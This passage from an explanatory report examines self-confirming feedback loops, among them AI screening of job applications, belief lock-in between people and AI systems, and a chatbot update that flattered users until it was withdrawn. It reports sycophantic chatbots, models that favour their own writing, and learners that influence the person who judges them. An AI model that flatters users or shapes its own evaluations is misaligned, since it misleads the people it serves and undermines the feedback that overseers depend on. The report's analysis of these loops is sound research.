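Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. This advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. It would probably be smaller in practice, because the models in the experiment compared only the summaries, while an employer's model would also see each person's experience and education. Some of the preference may also be deserved. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which help from an algorithm improved applicants' writing and raised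 their chance of being hired.

Applicants who learn about such a preference have good reason to use AI, and each one who does lowers the others' chances. Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete for 20 interviews, and an AI-written application is always 50% more likely to succeed than a human-written one.

| Applicants who use AI | Chance of an interview with AI | Chance without AI |
|---|---|---|
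| 0 | – | 20% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| 50 | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| 90 | 20.7% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 20% | – |

The first applicants to use AI gain a lot. Once everyone uses it, each has the same chance as at the start, but nobody can safely go back to writing their own application. Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of access to a good model to a tax on taking part in the market.

The employer's records will also appear to support the grader. With 90 AI users, about 93% of shortlisted applications will be AI-written. If the employer then trains a new screening model on successful applications, it will learn to associate AI-written text with good candidates. Xu and colleagues suggest that the style of the dominant models could become entrenched this way, but they have no data from successive rounds of hiring.

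This loop would be easier to break than many others, because how good an employee is does not depend on who wrote the CV. An employer could interview some of the applicants the model rejected. Xu and colleagues also reduced the bias by 17–63% with simple changes, such as telling the model to ignore where a text came from or having it vote alongside smaller models with a weaker preference.

### Beliefs that pass back and forth

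People learn from AI models that themselves learn from what people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could make a whole population confident of something false. In their mathematical model, people repeatedly but imperfectly measure some quantity and report their beliefs to an AI system, which combines the reports and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion, so they count the same evidence twice.

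Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the system's. With *n* people, each round trip multiplies the weight of old opinions by

*n* × λ₁ × λ₂.

Suppose there are 100 people, λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 0.1. Their product is 2, so old opinions double in weight with every round trip, and new measurements soon make no difference. If λ₁ falls to 0.05, the product is 0.5 and new measurements gradually correct the old errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if the product is 1 or less, and to something else if it is greater. Retraining the imaginary video service's forecasts had a similar threshold.

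The theorem leaves open how far from the truth people end up, and the error may be small. If 100 people's first measurements are each typically off by 10, their average is typically off by only 1, so the group may settle on a value that is nearly right. The threshold is easy to cross only because the system adds up everyone's confidence. If it gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01 instead, the product would equal λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the system more than their own measurements. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

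The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 copies of a small GPT model, which held opinions on political and social questions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy summarised the group's opinions, and the rest consulted it as an expert. On all four questions, the group moved close to one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the expert, and they gave them no new evidence.

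Evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. The variety of ideas in users' messages, measured mainly on morality, politics and religion, fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

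Qiu and colleagues reasonably call this early-stage evidence. The messages show only what people asked about, and someone who starts using a chatbot for work may mention fewer moral questions without changing any opinions. The new versions also differed from the old ones in more than the age of their training data. Even a real fall in variety would not show that users had come to believe something false.

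### Complaints and competition

The GPT-4o episode is evidence that users can resist a system trained to please them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, even though it had done well in trials and the company had a commercial reason to keep it. Many of those who complained had used ChatGPT before the update and could compare the two versions. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues used only one version of the chatbot, so they could not tell that another would have challenged them.

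Users are less likely to complain about harm they do not notice. If a booking tool fails and the chatbot talks the user out of the trip, the user may never learn about the failure. A person who feels vindicated after a quarrel has no obvious reason to object. If only 2% of users receive bad advice, most people who try the chatbot will also find nothing wrong with it.

Competition could help if people who want candid advice can find it elsewhere. In the models by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, rivals limit a firm's power to steer people towards outcomes they don't want. Rivals may not stop a firm from offering flattery that people like. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, and suggest that regulators require tests of a model's behaviour before its release. Their evidence is that, after a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, people said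 they would use it again. A longer trial in which people could switch freely between a candid chatbot and a flattering one would show whether they still preferred flattery after trying both.

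## What the cases share, and how to test for self-confirmation

ChatGPT's users could compare the flattering update with an earlier version, but in several of the other cases nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

The table compares the eight cases. The argument for a rival objective can fail because nobody collects the evidence for it (*missing evidence*), because the people it would help have gone (*lost beneficiaries*), or because people now judge by other standards (*changed standards*).

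| Case | Metric | What the system changes | Does the loop confirm the system? | Rival objective, and how it loses its case | Has anyone broken the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route guidance | Travel time | Traffic | Mostly no: drivers fill a road forecast to be clear | Predictable journeys and quiet streets; missing evidence | Google tested an alternative in ten cities, and it did better |
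| Road building | Vehicle delay | Roads, and where people live | Yes, though national traffic forecasts were too high | Travel without a car; lost beneficiaries | Partly: California changed its environmental test |
| Police patrols | Recorded crime | Crime records | Yes for offences that patrols discover, no for crimes they deter | Equal treatment of districts; missing evidence | In simulations, by discounting records from heavily patrolled districts |
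| Medical forecasts | Accuracy of the forecast | Patients' outcomes | Yes if doctors withhold treatment, no if a warning prompts it | Survival; missing evidence | Partly: researchers compared hospitals that rarely withdraw life support |
| Services and lenders | Average accuracy | Who remains in the data | Yes | Good service for small groups; lost beneficiaries and, for lenders, missing evidence | In simulations only |
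| Social media feeds | Engagement | Posts, the accounts people follow and possibly their tastes | Partly | What users say they want; possibly changed standards | Partly: Facebook weakened its boost for reshared civic and health posts |
| Learners that influence their tests | Score over many rounds | Later test data, or the person who judges | Yes | The person's earlier wishes; changed standards | In simulations, with mixed success |
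| Chatbots | Users' approval | Users' view of their own conduct | Yes, in experiments | Candid advice; changed standards | Yes: OpenAI withdrew the update within days |

### What makes a loop strong

A lender sees repayments only from the people it lends to, so an error can be completely invisible in its records. A police force has less control over its data because residents also report crimes. In the urn model, even a few such reports prevented complete runaway feedback.

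An independent signal can also expose a failure quickly. Burr and colleagues cite research by Binder and colleagues on electric cars that all charge when electricity is cheap. Charging then makes sense for each car, but together the cars can create a peak in demand that destabilises the grid. The grid's operator measures demand without relying on the charging software, so this problem is hard to miss.

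Loops are also stronger when reversal is slow or expensive. OpenAI restored its earlier model in about a day, but a city would need decades to change suburbs built around cars. Burr and colleagues give the example of two competing standards for communication between vehicles. As cities and carmakers invest in equipment for one, switching to the other becomes harder.

Finally, someone has to be able to observe the alternative. Merton could point to industries where Black workers had already joined unions, and researchers studying cardiac arrest could look at South Korea and Italy. If every hospital in the world had followed the same rule for withdrawing life support, those researchers would have had no comparison.

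Eight cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters. The table may also underrepresent loops whose alternative nobody could observe, because they would probably leave too little evidence to be included.

### Withholding the system's action at random

A company or hospital can find out whether its system changes outcomes by randomly withholding the system's output from some cases. A platform might switch off its ranking for some users, and a hospital might hide a model's forecasts from some doctors, as in the medical trials that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. If outcomes then differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the system caused the difference.

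Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a version that works before anyone has trained a model. A coin toss gives each case a yes-or-no prediction, people act on it, and the researchers compare the outcomes of the two groups. A doctor's own predictions would not work, because the doctor would predict death for the sickest patients, who will die more often than others even if the prediction has no influence.

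At the usual 5% significance threshold, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group is equivalent to

3.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference between the two outcome rates and *p* is their average. If 40% of patients survive under one prediction and 20% under the other, the formula gives 41 patients per group. If the rates are 22% and 20%, it gives about 3,200. Both numbers are too low for planning a trial. The formula gives the size at which a typical result only just reaches the threshold, so a trial that small would miss the effect about half of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many patients.

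Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They found that placement affected clicks in the men's section but found no effect in the women's. The effect for men was so small that the method detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 records.

The method can also miss large effects that cancel out. If a prediction raises survival by 20 percentage points for half the patients and lowers it by 20 for the rest, the overall rate stays the same. So a negative result can't rule out influence, though a positive result is good evidence of it.

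Random predictions would often be unethical. A hospital couldn't choose patients for palliative care at random, for example. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if testing is too costly or unethical and the effects are subtle, it may be inappropriate to use a model at all unless another method can detect its influence. Withholding a forecast is easier to defend, because the control group still gets ordinary care. It is easier still to defend if a hospital can't introduce the system everywhere at once and draws lots to decide which wards go first. But if the system works, patients in the control group miss its benefits while they wait, so the trial needs a rule for stopping early.

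### Accepting cases the system would reject

A lender can learn about the people it refuses only by approving some of them. Suppose a default costs a bank four times what a repaid loan earns, and the bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year because it thinks only 70% of them would repay. It now approves 200 of them at random.

If 70% repay, as the bank estimates, it loses as much as it would earn on 100 repaid loans. If 90% repay, it gains that amount and learns that it has been giving up about 50 times as much every year. With 200 loans, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, small enough to tell 70% from 90%.

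The test can also harm borrowers. If 70% repay, 60 of the 200 default and may find it harder to borrow again. Smaller loans would do less damage but would be a weaker test, because some people can repay a small loan and not a large one. The results also describe only the people who apply now, and different people might apply if the bank relaxed its rules permanently.

### An experiment on search engines

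Outsiders can seldom run tests like these on a company's system. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes a way to test Google and Bing without the companies' help. The researchers wanted to know how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page, a question that came from a competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's owner, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison services down its search results while showing its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

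They built a Chrome extension. Whenever a participant searched, it hid the results, picked an arrangement at random, then showed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. Some pages kept their original order. On others, the extension swapped two of the top three results, hid adverts or shopping boxes, or did both. On Bing it only ever swapped the first two results. It recorded the position of each click, but not what people searched for or which sites they visited.

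The researchers recruited 85 people personally or by email and collected nearly 57,000 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. They discarded data from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and records in which the extension could not reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

| Change to a Google page | Fall in the affected result's share of clicks |
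|---|---|
| Top result moved to second place | 44% (from 43% of clicks to 24%) |
| Top result moved to third place | About 63% |
| Second result moved to third place | 39% |
| Shopping boxes shown | 23% for the top result |
| Shopping boxes shown and top result moved to second place | 53% |
| Adverts and shopping boxes shown and top result moved to second place | 66% |

The last three rows cover only searches for which Google normally showed a shopping box, about 3% of the total.

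In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all the rankings as close to performatively stable. An analyst with click records from only one ranking would have found little reason to change it. Google's top result also got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there, so Google's original order had some merit.

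To estimate Google's power over another business, the researchers imagine a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them when the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the page removes about 53% of clicks from those positions, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. The 70% is an assumption. The 80% is near the top of the range in the Commission's decision, which reported that such services got up to 82% of their traffic through Google. Hardt and colleagues point out that the effect of any single action is a lower bound on a firm's performative power.

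The participants were not a representative sample, and they made only about 600 searches on Bing. Because the experiment measured clicks, it can't show whether users were worse off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that extending such results from single users to everyone at once requires assuming that one person's clicks do not affect another's. That assumption is reasonable over a short period, but over several years a site that loses most of its visitors may close, leaving the remaining visitors unable to click on it.

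### Detecting drift that a model causes itself

A company may notice that its data are changing without knowing whether its own model is the cause. Many monitoring tools raise an alarm when a model's error rate rises, but a self-confirming loop can leave errors unchanged or reduce them. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues tested a popular tool of this kind on simulated loops, and it missed all of them. A tool that monitored the incoming data detected most of the loops, but it could not distinguish changes caused by the model from other changes.

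They suggest instead switching between predictions on a fixed schedule. Suppose a bank screens card payments for fraud. For a test group of payments, it ignores its model, passes everything under £50 and blocks everything above. It reverses the rule after every 1,000 payments. If fraudsters move to whichever range the bank is passing, the mix of payments will shift back and forth with the rule. Changes from other causes, such as Christmas shopping, are unlikely to follow the same schedule.

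In simulations, the method detected strong loops reliably and coped well with gradual changes from other causes. But it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without a loop, which is high for a test with a 1% significance threshold. The researchers also added artificial loops to three real datasets. The method worked well on loans and water quality but failed on card fraud, where only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent. They knew of no real dataset with a confirmed loop, so the method's performance in practice is unknown.

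The test also has to happen early, because once a model reaches a stable point, the data stop changing and there is no drift to detect, even if the model still influences every outcome. Like random predictions, the test requires deliberate errors, which would be unacceptable in much of medicine. Calculating the strength of feedback from two rounds of retraining avoids such errors, but works only if nothing else changes.

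### Stabilising a loop with few releases

A company that finds a loop may want to stop its model from endlessly chasing its own effects. Each attempt can be expensive. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In their September 2026 paper, they show how to find a stable random mixture of models in roughly

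*d* × log(1/*g*)

releases. Here *d* is the number of adjustable settings, and *g* is how much lower the loss of the best single model could be on the data that the mixture produces. After each release, the company works out which changes to the settings would reduce the loss on the new data, and uses this to rule out a large part of the remaining possibilities.

Reducing *g* from 1% to 0.01% takes only about twice as many releases, whereas it would take 100 times as many if the number of releases grew in proportion to 1/*g*. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when *g* is small.

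The mixture needs about as many models as the company has released, which may be awkward to run. If feedback is weak enough for ordinary retraining to converge, the company can instead use one model whose settings are the mixture's average. The method requires a convex loss (one without separate dips where a search could get stuck), which excludes most neural networks. It also assumes that the data depend only on the current model. That would not be true in the bus company's town, where people who bought cars after the cuts would still have them if the old timetable returned.

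A stable mixture may still be a bad one, for example when a lender's records contain only approved borrowers. Farina and Perdomo note that there are fewer methods for finding optimal models than stable ones, and that all of them require strong assumptions about how people respond.

### When a small trial gives the wrong answer

Suppose the bus company restores its late bus for four weeks to see whether anyone wants it. People who bought cars will not sell them for such a short trial, and people who found day jobs will not go back to nights. Ten passengers ride each evening, and the company concludes there is no demand. If it had guaranteed the service for five years, 200 people might have planned their lives around it. Similarly, in the bridge example, persuading ten commuters to take the bus would only inconvenience them, but persuading fifty would clear the jam.

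Small trials can also make a change look better than it is. The first job applicants to use AI gain an advantage that disappears once everyone uses it, and a side street that saves time for a few drivers would jam if everyone took it.

A better trial changes conditions across whole towns or hospitals and lasts long enough for people to adapt, but it has fewer units to compare. Suppose a government draws lots to give two of four towns a new bus network. Even if the network does nothing, there is a one-in-six chance that those two towns will both do better than the other two. If five of ten towns get the network, the chance that all five will do better than all the others is only 1 in 252, but the trial costs far more.

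Burr and colleagues point out that gradual changes leave time to learn and adjust. But if a change works only above some threshold, a government that introduces it in stages may see only failures and give up too soon.

### Setting and reviewing the metric

A medical trial can show that a policy saves 20 lives and gives 100 people side effects, but not how much the side effects should count. Fybish and Susnjak describe two attitudes to a model's influence. One is to welcome it when the effects are good, and the other is to counteract it. They report Khosrowi's argument that neither is satisfactory. People who welcome the influence may let their values shape forecasts until the forecasts lose credibility, while those who counteract it may lose benefits such as warnings that prevent harm.

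Institutions therefore have to decide who sets the metric and who may challenge it. There is little evidence on which arrangements break feedback loops. In the clearest success among these cases, OpenAI reversed its update after users complained, not after a formal audit.

Judging a system by several metrics helps only if the extra ones can change a decision. Facebook surveyed its users, but according to Stepanov it still chose what to launch based on engagement. A minimum standard protects a neglected aim better than a weighted score, in which higher ticket sales could make up for the loss of every late bus. But companies can game minimum standards too. If the council required a bus after 10.30 p.m., the company could run one at 10.40, twenty minutes before the cleaners finish work. Extra metrics also cost money, as California's developers found when most local governments kept the old delay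 test alongside the new one.

A scheduled review lets people check regularly whether the metric still fits the objective. Reviewers need evidence from before the system came into use, such as the hospital's old records in the radiotherapy example, or from a place that doesn't use it, because current records may lack the cases that matter. But a review may have little effect. British road evaluations still missed induced traffic long after the 1994 report.

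Outside researchers can measure things that a company has no reason to measure. The search experiment shows that they can sometimes do so without storing sensitive data. But a browser extension can only rearrange what appears on a user's screen, so it would not help them find out whether a bank had refused the wrong people. Records may also be missing, as The Markup found with police patrols, so a right of access would need to come with a duty to keep records.

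It also helps if the judge does not depend on the system. A chatbot company could ask the other person in a quarrel whether the advice was fair, although that person has a stake in the answer and the user may not want them to see the conversation. A judge can also be only partly independent. For example, common hospital practice had shaped the expectations of the specialists who reviewed deaths after cardiac arrest.
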